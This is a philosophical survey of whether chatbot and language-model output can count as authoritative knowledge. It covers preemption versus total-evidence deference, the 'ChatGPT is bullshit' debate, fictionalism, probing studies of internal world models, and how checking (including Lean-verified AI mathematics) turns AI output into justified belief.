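According to Hauswald's definition, which Mizrahi quotes, a user who defers to a model treats its outputs as signs of truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the belief they suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth. A thermometer reading would pass this test too, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that people do not usually regard clocks, calculators or measuring instruments as authorities, because these have no expertise, judgement or responsibility. The paper accepts that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. This condition is hard to meet for a general chatbot, because its users would need to know which topics it handles badly.

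Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, which is relative to a person, a subject and a goal. A source is a recognised authority for someone if it is in a much better position than they are on the subject and is able and prepared to help, and if the person correctly believes this. A chatbot might therefore be an authority on bridge collapses for a schoolchild but not for an engineer who studies flutter.

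The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should replace the hearer's own reasons, which philosophers call preemption. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the idea to Joseph Raz's work on authority. Lange calls the version for machines AI preemptionism and explains that it rests mainly on an argument from track records. According to this argument, if a source is reliably better than its user, any compromise between the source's verdict and the user's own opinion risks lowering the user's accuracy.

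A simple case shows why this view is attractive. If a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a user does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 42% of the questions. The system will be right in six of every seven disagreements. A user who always follows the system will be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for one who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin.

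But people do not have to settle disagreements with a coin, and sometimes they have evidence that the system lacks. Imagine a system that reads chest scans and is right in 90% of the cases where it reports a tumour. It reports one in a patient who, as the doctor knows, once had an operation that can leave a scar on the lung. The system had no access to the patient's history. Suppose too that such a history is four times as common among patients for whom the report is wrong as among those for whom it is right. The doctor can multiply the odds that the report is right by one quarter:

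$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{9}{4},\qquad P(\text{tumour})=\frac{9}{9+4}\approx 0.69$$

The doctor should now be about 69% confident that there is a tumour. A doctor who follows preemption stays at 90%, because her own evidence no longer counts. Both figures make a tumour more likely than not. But if the history were twenty times as common among the wrong reports, the probability would fall to 31%, and a doctor who followed preemption would hold a belief that is probably false.

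The calculation assumes that the system hasn't already used the evidence. If it had learned to recognise such scars on the scan, its report might already allow for this one, and the doctor would be counting the scar twice.

The case also raises the difficulty about domains again. The system is right in 90% of all its tumour reports but in 69% of those about patients with this history. A preemptionist who defined the domain narrowly enough would reach the same figure as someone who weighs all the evidence. But the doctor has to use what she knows about the patient to choose that domain, so she is still relying on her own reasons.

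Lange has three objections to preemption and thinks all of them are stronger for machines than for people. First, users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. Second, a system can shape what its users see, so that misplaced trust reinforces itself, and it may show none of the hesitation or incoherence that exposes an unreliable human expert. Third, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict has nothing left to reason with. The point about missing signs of failure fits image classifiers better than language models, whose answers often include doubts and reasons, though these are not always accurate.

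Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is one reason that the user adds to his or her own. He turns this into a rule. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of these situations:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
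- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The scar is a reason of the last kind. But the rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the four situations arises, the user defers, and a layperson who knows nothing about the subject will often have no reasons to add. When one does arise, the rule does not specify how much to lower one's confidence, so it is more useful for identifying when to stop and think than for weighing evidence. The doctor in the example has good independent evidence and should still think a tumour more likely than not.

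Lange also expects it to keep human experts in practice, because they have to watch for reasons to override the system. But noticing such reasons takes the skill that experts may lose by deferring, so a hospital would probably have to train that skill separately. He accepts that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities.

### Whether an authority must be accountable or understand

Mizrahi gives two arguments against treating language models as authorities. One applies Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, talk that shows no concern for truth. The other is that a source worthy of epistemic respect must be able to take responsibility for its statements, and a language model cannot. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a similar difficulty in research. Philosophers have appealed to trust between accountable agents to explain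 how scientists depend on one another's work, but scientists in many fields now also depend on opaque AI applications, which are not agents.

These arguments may show that "authority" and "trust" are the wrong words, but they don't show that a user cannot learn from a model. People learn the temperature from a thermometer without holding it responsible. Accountability can still affect how reliable a system is, since a manufacturer that has to pay for bad instruments has a motive to test them.

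In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. They therefore deny that people are obliged to rely on a system just because its predictions are highly accurate. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, they think AI can hold "weak authority" in certain contexts. They also think that a person who uses a system properly can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. In the tumour example, the doctor and the scan-reading system together would be a good candidate, since the doctor supplies the history and the system supplies the reading.

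Experts plausibly need understanding, because people consult them about cases that nobody has seen before. It is harder to argue that every source that deserves deference needs it. A sailor does well to trust a table of tide times over his own guess, even though the table has no understanding. Ferrario and colleagues could answer that the people who compiled the table understood tides. If so, the understanding need not be in the source, and the question for a language model is whether people's understanding of a subject reliably shapes its answers.

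In medicine the dispute is also about method. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that authority in medicine rests on the scientific method behind medical practice, and that medical AI uses a different method. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* compares this with the view of the bioethicist Alex John London that not every clinical decision rests on a full causal explanation, and that in some cases reliable performance under varied conditions may matter more than a transparent process. The veterinary article accepts that opaque systems can be reliable after adequate testing, but sides with Kerasidou and Kerasidou in distinguishing reliability from authority. London's point seems stronger when a patient only wants to know whether a tumour is present, but a patient who asks what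 caused the tumour, or how it would respond to a different treatment, needs causal knowledge that an accurate scan reader may not provide.

### Instrument, expert or both

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes an argument from which much of this debate starts: laypeople cannot see into the reasoning of AI systems or human experts, so both deserve the same blind trust. In the summary of a talk at the Collège de France, Boisseau also objects to describing such systems as capable of "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". Her doubt about opacity seems right, because a fortune-teller's methods are opaque too, and opacity is no reason to trust a fortune-teller. Patients trust doctors because of their training, licences and results, and an AI system would need comparable evidence in its favour.

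Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison is meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert, and they argue that Boisseau's objections to the comparison fail. They regard AI as a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, stays closer to the instrument view, treating AI systems in research as measuring instruments that learn, without attributing strong agency to them. Scientists who use such instruments hand over part of the inference along with the measurement. An ordinary thermometer also has some inference built in, since its maker had to work out how far the liquid rises for each degree, but the user can look that rule up. A learned instrument may contain rules that nobody has written down.

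Whether a system is called an instrument or an expert matters mainly because people check the two differently. They compare an instrument's readings with known values and look up its working range. With an expert, they can also ask for reasons and raise objections. A chatbot can be checked in both ways, and Lange suggests that users who notice an overlooked reason could put it to the system and ask for an updated assessment. Someone who doubts the resonance sentence could point out that a steady wind has no beat, and ask again why the bridge fell. The new answer may well be "flutter", but a model that changes its answer after every objection would also drop a correct answer after a bad objection. A changed answer is good evidence only if the model responds differently to sound and unsound objections, and testers would have to measure that separately from the accuracy of its first answers.

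## The view that AI text is produced without regard for truth

A model that abandons correct answers as readily as wrong ones would resemble a person who talks to please and doesn't care whether what he says is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such talk "bullshit", and Mizrahi uses this concept to argue against treating language models as authorities. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output, including the parts that are true, is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

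*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Frankfurt's distinction between the liar and the bullshitter. A liar tries to lead the hearer away from what he believes is true, while a bullshitter is trying neither to report the truth nor to conceal it, and hides this indifference from the audience. A typical example is a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound as if he has. What he says may still be true.

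Hicks and colleagues noticed that some of Frankfurt's examples involve speakers who are indifferent to truth but don't try to hide it. Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, told him when she was ill that she felt like a run-over dog. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she wasn't trying to deceive him about that. They therefore call speech that is indifferent to truth "hard bullshit" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their agenda, and "soft bullshit" if the speaker doesn't.

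### The argument from indifference

Their case for the soft kind has five steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit, of at least the soft kind, if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
4. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to continue a text convincingly, with accuracy at most a side effect.
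5. Either way it is indifferent to truth, so it produces at least soft bullshit.

One objection is that rocks have no intentions either, yet we don't call them bullshitters. Hicks and colleagues answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of statements. They are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. If a system's function counts as something like an intention, then a system whose function is to imitate a human speaker is in a sense trying to pass for one. They admit that this depends on disputed views about minds.

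Hicks and colleagues reject the word "hallucination", the usual name for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. They object because a person who hallucinates has a faulty perception, while a chatbot perceives nothing and does nothing unusual when it goes wrong. In the constructed bridge answer, the same procedure would have produced the correct date and the incorrect cause. They conclude that a chatbot is doing the same thing when it is right as when it is wrong, which suggests that its true answers are no better founded than its false ones.

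### Whether indifference cuts the link with truth

This last step doesn't follow. A thermometer's right and wrong readings also come from the same process, as do accurate and mistaken human memories. A shared process is compatible with any rate of error. Frankfurt's concept concerns the speaker's motive, but a statement's value as evidence depends on whether the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different.

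Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, uses a helpful example but confuses a speaker's indifference to truth with his statement's lack of connection to it. A friend who likes to pass for an insomniac claims to have slept three hours. If the listener knows that he always understates his sleep, she can infer that he slept longer. If he has no idea how long he slept and says "three" because it sounds low, she can infer nothing. Landes concludes that lying has a connection to the truth that bullshit lacks. But if the friend read the figure off a sleep tracker to save himself the trouble of inventing one, the listener would have good evidence, even though he still didn't care about accuracy.

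The doctor in the tumour example was applying Bayes' rule, which also makes this point exact. Let $p$ be a claim and $S$ the event that a source states it:

$$\frac{P(p\mid S)}{P(\neg p\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid p)}{P(S\mid \neg p)}\times\frac{P(p)}{P(\neg p)}$$

The fraction after the equals sign is how often the source states the claim when it is true, divided by how often the source states it when it is false. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and the statement provides no evidence about the claim. If the fraction is 9, a listener who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should now think it is 90% likely. The formula does not include what the source wants or cares about.

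Hicks and colleagues allow that a chatbot may do better than chance, because people write more truths than falsehoods and so a true sentence is often a likely one. That is enough to make some of its statements evidence. For particular kinds of claim, though, a chatbot can be almost as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true. Hicks and colleagues cite a case in which ChatGPT, when asked for evidence, supplied five references to papers that did not exist. A model that invents references in this way would probably produce one whether or not a suitable paper existed.

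Landes also describes a way to learn from a source that deserves no trust. A visitor to an art museum, hoping to sound clever, remarks that the village behind Monet's haystacks shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the painting and sees that this is right. When he admits that he made it up, she can keep her belief because it no longer depends on him. Landes recommends using language models in the same way, for claims within the reader's "epistemic reach", such as whether a piece of code works or a moral argument holds up. The advice is sound, but it doesn't help with claims that readers cannot check, which are the ones they most need a source for.

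### Whether only an agent can be indifferent

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, calls the charge a category mistake because Frankfurt was describing speakers who ought to care about truth and don't, and a program can no more fail to care than a mathematical function can. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, agrees that language models have no motives and suggests "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" instead. That phrase fits some users of these models. A student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is accurate is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, but a student who checks every line of the same essay is not.

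The soft definition was meant to avoid this objection by requiring only a lack of concern for truth, but that makes it too broad. A pocket calculator displays what look like answers and has no concern for truth, yet people are right to rely on it. Hicks and colleagues could reply that engineers design calculators to be accurate and chatbots to be convincing. That distinction is fair, but it shifts the argument from a lack of concern, which all machines share, to the aims of a particular machine's builders.

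Fisher (2024) reaches a similar position in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. Fisher holds that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing its answer for truth, and that a model with appropriate guardrails need not bullshit. Whether a model bullshits then depends on how it works, and two chatbots could differ in this as two people do.

### Chatbot output as fiction

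If there is no agent behind the text, we may doubt that it means anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes three kinds of theory that imply it doesn't. On the first, words refer to things through causal chains or social relations that chatbots lack. On the second, meaning comes from what a speaker intends to communicate. On the third, meaning depends on speakers following conventions, which requires the ability to do otherwise. Yet people can learn the capital of Burkina Faso by asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Mallory proposes that chatbot text is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe.

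In the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, a prop is an object that determines what the players of a game are to imagine. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger on stage, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text can lead a reader to imagine that a character has stated something, without the reader believing that anyone has. Some games of make-believe also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot briefly pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where the town is.

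Mallory treats a calculator as a prop too. Its user pretends to ask it a question, and gains knowledge because its outputs reliably match the correct answers. People can pretend to question a Ouija board in the same way, but its answers are not reliably correct. This form of fictionalism is therefore compatible with learning from chatbots, and Mallory leaves the question of which chatbots deserve trust to separate research.

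In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant (2025) also concludes that a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction, but is much more critical of people who use chatbots to find out about the world. Ruyant starts from the idea that norms of proper use determine what a model represents. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even when a lost tourist misuses it in Brussels. On this view, a language model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate. When it completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word, not a type of astronomical object. A user who takes the answer as a description of the world is therefore misusing the model.

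One of Ruyant's reasons is that developers train these models on text instead of data about the world, but a historian can learn about a war from documents alone. The appeal to norms also weakens the conclusion, because Ruyant counts entrenched practice and the makers' instructions among the sources of norms. Companies now offer chatbots as a way to get information, and many people use them for that. Ruyant says vendors are encouraging misuse, but a theory that bases proper use on makers and practice gives little reason to overrule both.

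Mallory's choice between pretence and mass delusion also leaves out the simpler possibility that people rely on words without believing or pretending that someone is speaking. A passenger who reads "Platform 4" on a departure board gives the words their usual English meaning and relies on them because such boards are usually right. Many users probably read a chatbot's answer about a date in the same way. Pretence seems a better description of role-play, where the program is supposed to be somebody. *Fictionalism about Personas* similarly argues that the personas language models take on are fictional characters and not mental states of the model.

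### Seven differences and "epistemia"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a broader case that does not depend on Frankfurt. They divide human judgment into seven stages, match each with a stage of text generation, and find that the two differ at every stage.

| Difference | Human judgment | Text generation, on their account |
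|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Starts from perception and social experience | Starts from text |
| Parsing | Picks out objects, people and intentions | Cuts text into tokens |
| Experience | Uses memories, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Uses statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Has goals and emotions | Has no aims of its own |
| Causality | Reasons with causes and counterfactuals | Relies on surface correlations |
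| Metacognition | Monitors uncertainty and can suspend judgment | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Reflects identity, morals and real stakes | Predicts words and bears no consequences |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a language model as writing an answer by a random walk from one token to the next. Nothing in this procedure labels a continuation true or false. They call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine leaves people to compare several documents, while a chatbot gives them one finished answer. They hold that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate. They regard document retrieval and other tools as only "partial mitigations", which may worsen the problem by making the output more persuasive.

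Some of the comparisons are unfair to the model. In one example, a model reads a transcript containing the words "say that again and see what happens" and misses a threat that a person would have heard in the speaker's voice. But a person who had only the transcript couldn't hear the voice either. The claim about metacognition is also too strong. A model has to produce an output, but the output can be "I don't know", and testers can measure whether it gives that answer when it should. The last difference, that a model faces no consequences for a wrong answer, is harder to dispute.

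Epistemia seems more convincing as a warning about readers than as a description of machines. The sailor with the tide table also gets a finished answer without weighing any evidence, and on most theories he knows when the tide will turn if he has good reason to trust the table. But a chatbot presents interpretations in the same form as tide times. If the bridge answer had given flutter as the cause instead of resonance, its reader would have had the better explanation but still would not have learned that experts disagree about parts of it. Some philosophers reply that evaluation can take place in the human practices around a model, so its absence inside the model need not be a decisive objection.

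### What the probabilities depend on

Describing text generation as a random walk doesn't explain how the model arrives at its probabilities. In a 2023 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied this question using the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. They trained a small network, of the same general type as a language model, on games written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

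The researchers then trained probes, small programs for reading information from a network's internal activity, and found that these could recover the contents of each square. This alone did not show that the network used the information, so they altered the internal activity to match a different board, for instance one with a single disc changed to the other colour. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

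Later in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network stored the board in a simpler form than Li's group had thought, marking discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported that networks they had trained on taxi routes through Manhattan gave valid directions nearly every time. But the street map implied by those directions contained streets that could not exist, and performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. A network's internal model can therefore be good enough for ordinary questions but fail on unusual ones.

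Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research into the inner workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that the models merely imitate, provided that a theory of understanding guides the interpretation of the results. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines when a match between a model's internal structure and the world would count as representing the world.

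Othello has a few exact rules, so the experiment is weak evidence about how models handle bridges or wars. But it refutes the general claim that a system trained only to predict the next token cannot represent what the tokens describe. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on that claim when they write that language models do not form models of the world. Hicks and colleagues rely on it less, because a system could represent the world accurately and still be built to produce whatever sounds best. Mallory's argument is also largely unaffected, because a parrot's brain may well represent its surroundings even if the words it repeats mean nothing.

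### Premises about 2023 and premises about any language model

Hicks and colleagues argued partly from how poorly early chatbots used outside tools. Connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a mathematics program, had improved its answers to simple mathematical questions only moderately, and chatbots with search engines still made things up. They inferred that a model uses a database only to make its text more convincing. This inference was reasonable for the systems of the time, but it does not hold for language models in general. A retrieved page affects the content of the answer, and a tester can measure how often the two agree. However, retrieval guarantees at best a link to a document, and the document may be wrong. A system that retrieved one of the old physics textbooks would still repeat its error about resonance.

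Training on checkable answers creates a more direct link to facts. If a program fails its tests, training makes the model less likely to write similar programs, however convincing they look. The fourth step of the argument, that designers aim only at convincing text, is therefore false of models trained this way on programming or mathematics. It remains closer to the truth for explanations that no automatic test can mark, such as why a bridge fell. Some kinds of training also reward guessing.

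The premise that models have contact only with text is also out of date. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that since early 2023 models have become more multimodal, handling images or sound as well as text, and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that a model receives images in an already processed form and does not explore its surroundings as an animal does. That is true of a chatbot given a photograph, but a photograph of the fallen bridge still carries information about the bridge.

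Other premises hold for any language model as defined here. Such a model draws each token from a probability distribution, uses the same procedure for true and false sentences, loses nothing by being wrong, and can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. A reader of the bridge answer should therefore give no weight to how confidently it names resonance, and should ask what the model's choice of that word depended on.

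## The view that AI output is an interpretation until someone checks it

Many professionals treat a chatbot's answer as a draft, and some recent writers have developed this practice into a theory. They hold that whether an output is knowledge or only an interpretation depends less on what happened inside the model than on what people do with the text afterwards. For example, a chatbot's statement that "the new drug caused the rash" is a conjecture at first, but it may express knowledge once a doctor has gone through the patient's history, ruled out other causes and seen the rash clear after stopping the drug.

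### The practice-centred reply

Cabitza and Colombo (2026) developed the view in *Beyond Epistemia*, a reply to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, who had compared human judgment with text generation at seven stages. Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about epistemia, in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, but they think the comparison is unequal. It considers the human together with colleagues, a history and institutions that catch mistakes, but the model without its interface or the people who read its answers. Individual people also mistake correlations for causes and misjudge how certain they should be. Written records, replication and critical reviewers compensate for some of these errors.

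Cabitza and Colombo compare the generation of tokens to the movement of a pen. Even an exact description of the movement won't show whether the legal argument on the page is sound. Their most persuasive example involves two clinicians who use the same model. One just asks it a question. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. This clinician must also verify and countersign each statement before it enters the medical record. The model may generate text in nearly the same way for both, but the second clinician is much better placed to know whether the answer is right.

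The pen comparison goes too far, though. A pen writes sound and unsound arguments equally well, but one model can be far more accurate than another, and a model's internal workings affect how many errors reach the reviewer. Cabitza and Colombo also claim that the surrounding practice gives a statement its epistemic status in the first place, rather than compensating for what the model lacks. But a signature can change a statement's standing in a hospital without making it true. If tired clinicians countersigned everything, the signed records would still contain the model's mistakes. The view therefore also needs to require that the review would probably have had a different outcome if the statement had been false.

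### What a check has to do

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* works out a condition of this kind. It assesses a whole "arrangement", meaning a model together with the records, tools and reviewers that can affect a particular output. An arrangement has corrective control if it can detect and repair a new error, which takes five things:

- information about the relevant fact reaches the arrangement;
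- a mismatch between the output and the fact can register there;
- the checking signal does not simply repeat the error;
- the signal is specific enough to guide a response;
- the arrangement can act on it in time.

If a thermometer has a separately calibrated monitor that correctly raises an alert when the readings drift, but the staff ignore every alert, the first four conditions hold but the fifth does not, and nothing gets corrected. A chatbot's answer can present the opposite problem, where the reader is willing to act but has no information about the fact. A person or institution with that information can correct the text, but only the claims they check. A user who corrects a chatbot may change its answers for the rest of that conversation, but the next user gets the original mistake.

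Some invented figures show why the third condition is important. Suppose that 80% of a model's claims on a subject are right, and that a reviewer passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The probability that a claim is right, given that it has passed, is then

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.95}{0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.10}\approx 0.97$$

If a second model trained on much the same text replaces the reviewer, it might also pass 95% of the right claims but pass 90% of the wrong ones, because it makes the same mistakes as the first. A claim that passes would then be only 81% likely to be right, barely more than before the check.

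### Why explanations are harder to take on trust than facts

Someone who is told that Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and believes it, has the whole fact. An explanation of why the First World War began, however, has to select a few causes from many earlier events, weigh them against one another and leave out most rival accounts. A chatbot could write one paragraph that blames the German government and another that blames the system of alliances, with every sentence in both accurate. A reader who checked each sentence would find no error in either paragraph, because they disagree about which causes to include and how much weight to give them.

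Cabitza and Colombo argue that a correct statement can still be defective if it presents a contested interpretation as settled. They partly blame design, since an interface can make a plausible answer look final while the question is still open.

Many philosophers add that telling someone an explanation is not enough to give them understanding. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a parent tells a young child so. The child now knows the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and so doesn't understand why the house burned down. According to Alison Hills, someone who understands why a thing happened can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case in which the causes differ. A hearer can accept an explanation without gaining either ability.

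Paulina Sliwa disagrees. She argues that understanding why something happened is just knowing why it happened, which people often learn from others. Kenneth Boyd takes a middle position. He argues that a speaker can pass on "easy" understanding, which takes the hearer little effort to grasp, just by telling, even if harder subjects need more.

Boyd's position seems the most plausible, because so much depends on what the hearer already knows. If a friend says that a colleague is upset because her job application failed, most adults understand at once, since they know what rejection is like. So would an electrician who heard about the faulty wiring. But people often ask chatbots about subjects on which they lack this background. A chatbot may supply some of it by answering follow-up questions, which a book can't do, but the reader still has to work out how the pieces fit together. An expert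 can confirm that the explanation is correct, but can't understand it for the reader.

Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use*, worry that users will mistake a well-organised answer for their own understanding. Their example is a plan for a chatbot that retrieves stored documents. A company needs the documents to be current and open only to the right staff, while a hobbyist building a fictional companion needs the character to remember past conversations. Someone who can't see why these projects need different plans has the wording of a plan but doesn't understand it. Zhao and colleagues offer no data on how common this mistake is, but psychologists have studied a closely related one.

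### Illusions of understanding

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. The ratings fell after they tried to write out, step by step, how the devices work. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

In a 2024 article in Nature, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett argued that AI could spread such illusions through science. They described four roles that researchers hope AI will fill: summarising the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing data too large or complex for people, and judging research papers. In each role, scientists may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may also think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may treat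 the tools as objective even though the data and the developers have given them a particular standpoint. Messeri and Crockett based this on earlier psychology and philosophy, not on measurements of scientists using AI, so the article does not show how large the risk is. If they are right, checking may also be less reliable, because a reviewer who wrongly believes he understands an explanation may see no reason to test it, and two laboratories that rely on the same model may not be independent of each other.

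The engineering experiments by Chacón Sartori also show that a successful result can hide a wrong explanation. In each round, a language model looked at measurements, hypothesized a cause and chose a change to make. When it was speeding up programs, it saw only indirect signs of what the processor was doing. There, 72% of its changes helped, but only 41% of its hypotheses matched the measurements that followed. When it was tuning the training of a neural network, it saw the network's errors directly, and 60% of its changes helped while 90% of its hypotheses matched.

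In one case from the first task, the model explained that its change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran at most 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. Anyone who checked only the running time would have concluded that the model was right. In the other task, the model correctly traced unstable training to a change of method, but its remedy failed and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

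The experiments have limits beyond the small number of tasks. Chacón Sartori did not measure coherence separately, because the required output format was meant to guarantee it. A hypothesis counted as correct if the predicted measurement changed, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in these rates at 10 to 15 percentage points. The cache example doesn't depend on the exact rates, however, and it shows that testing whether advice works does not test the explanation that comes with it.

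### Mathematics, where a machine can check the steps

Mathematicians can check some AI output much more strictly. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from earlier ones. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, many with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean version might contain faults.

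Errors emerged within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the work to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs that Lean had not verified. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI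 a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The view that AI output is an interpretation until someone checks it fits this case well. The same model produced all the manuscripts, but readers have good reason to believe the results that Lean has verified and should treat the others as serious conjectures until an expert has read them.

Even Lean checks only part of what a reader wants to know. It can confirm that a conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented both a written proof and a Lean version of a result about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably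 does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Still, the Lean check doesn't verify the written proof, which people would read to find out why the result holds.

A check can also succeed without giving anyone much understanding. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The company asked five outside physicists to assess it. They checked that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language.

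The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is a similar case. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof in November. Independent mathematicians verified its steps with several proof-checking programs. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had hoped above all that a proof would show them why it was true. They now have excellent justification for believing it, but they have to look for that explanation in the code and so far have little understanding of why the theorem holds.

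### History and medicine, where no such checker exists

Historians have nothing like Lean, because no written rules fix how much a diplomatic telegram counts towards an explanation of a war. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer placed much of the responsibility for the First World War on Germany's leaders. In 2012 Christopher Clark described a crisis that several governments had produced together. Both worked from archives, and other experts examined their books closely, but historians still disagree about the causes. An AI explanation similar to either account could pass every check historians have and still be an interpretation. Checking can show at most that the explanation fits the evidence and treats competing explanations fairly.

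Medicine falls in between. Trials can show that a treatment works on average, and a test can identify an infection, but explaining one patient's illness is harder. If a patient takes an antibiotic and recovers, the drug may have killed the bacteria, or the patient may have had a virus that cleared up on its own. The recovery fits both explanations, just as the faster program fitted a wrong account of the processor.

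*Grounding Without Corrective Control* proposes an experiment in which researchers would give a model access to clinical guidelines, a measuring tool or both. The paper predicts that the guidelines would help mainly with questions about recommended treatment, and the tool with questions about a particular patient's condition. It reports no results, but the prediction is reasonable. The prediction also shows a limit of the countersigning system that Cabitza and Colombo describe, because a clinician can confirm that a passage matches the guideline without having checked why the patient is ill.

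### Whether people need to check at all

One objection to this view is that people know most things without checking them. Few people have verified the distance to the Moon or even their own date of birth. If people can't know something until they have checked it, hardly anyone knows these things, which is a much stranger conclusion than that people can learn from chatbots.

Defenders of the view can reply that somebody else has usually done the checking. A clerk recorded the birth from a signed form, and an encyclopaedia's editors can correct an entry when a reader complains. But a chatbot may have generated its sentence a second ago, and nobody has checked it.

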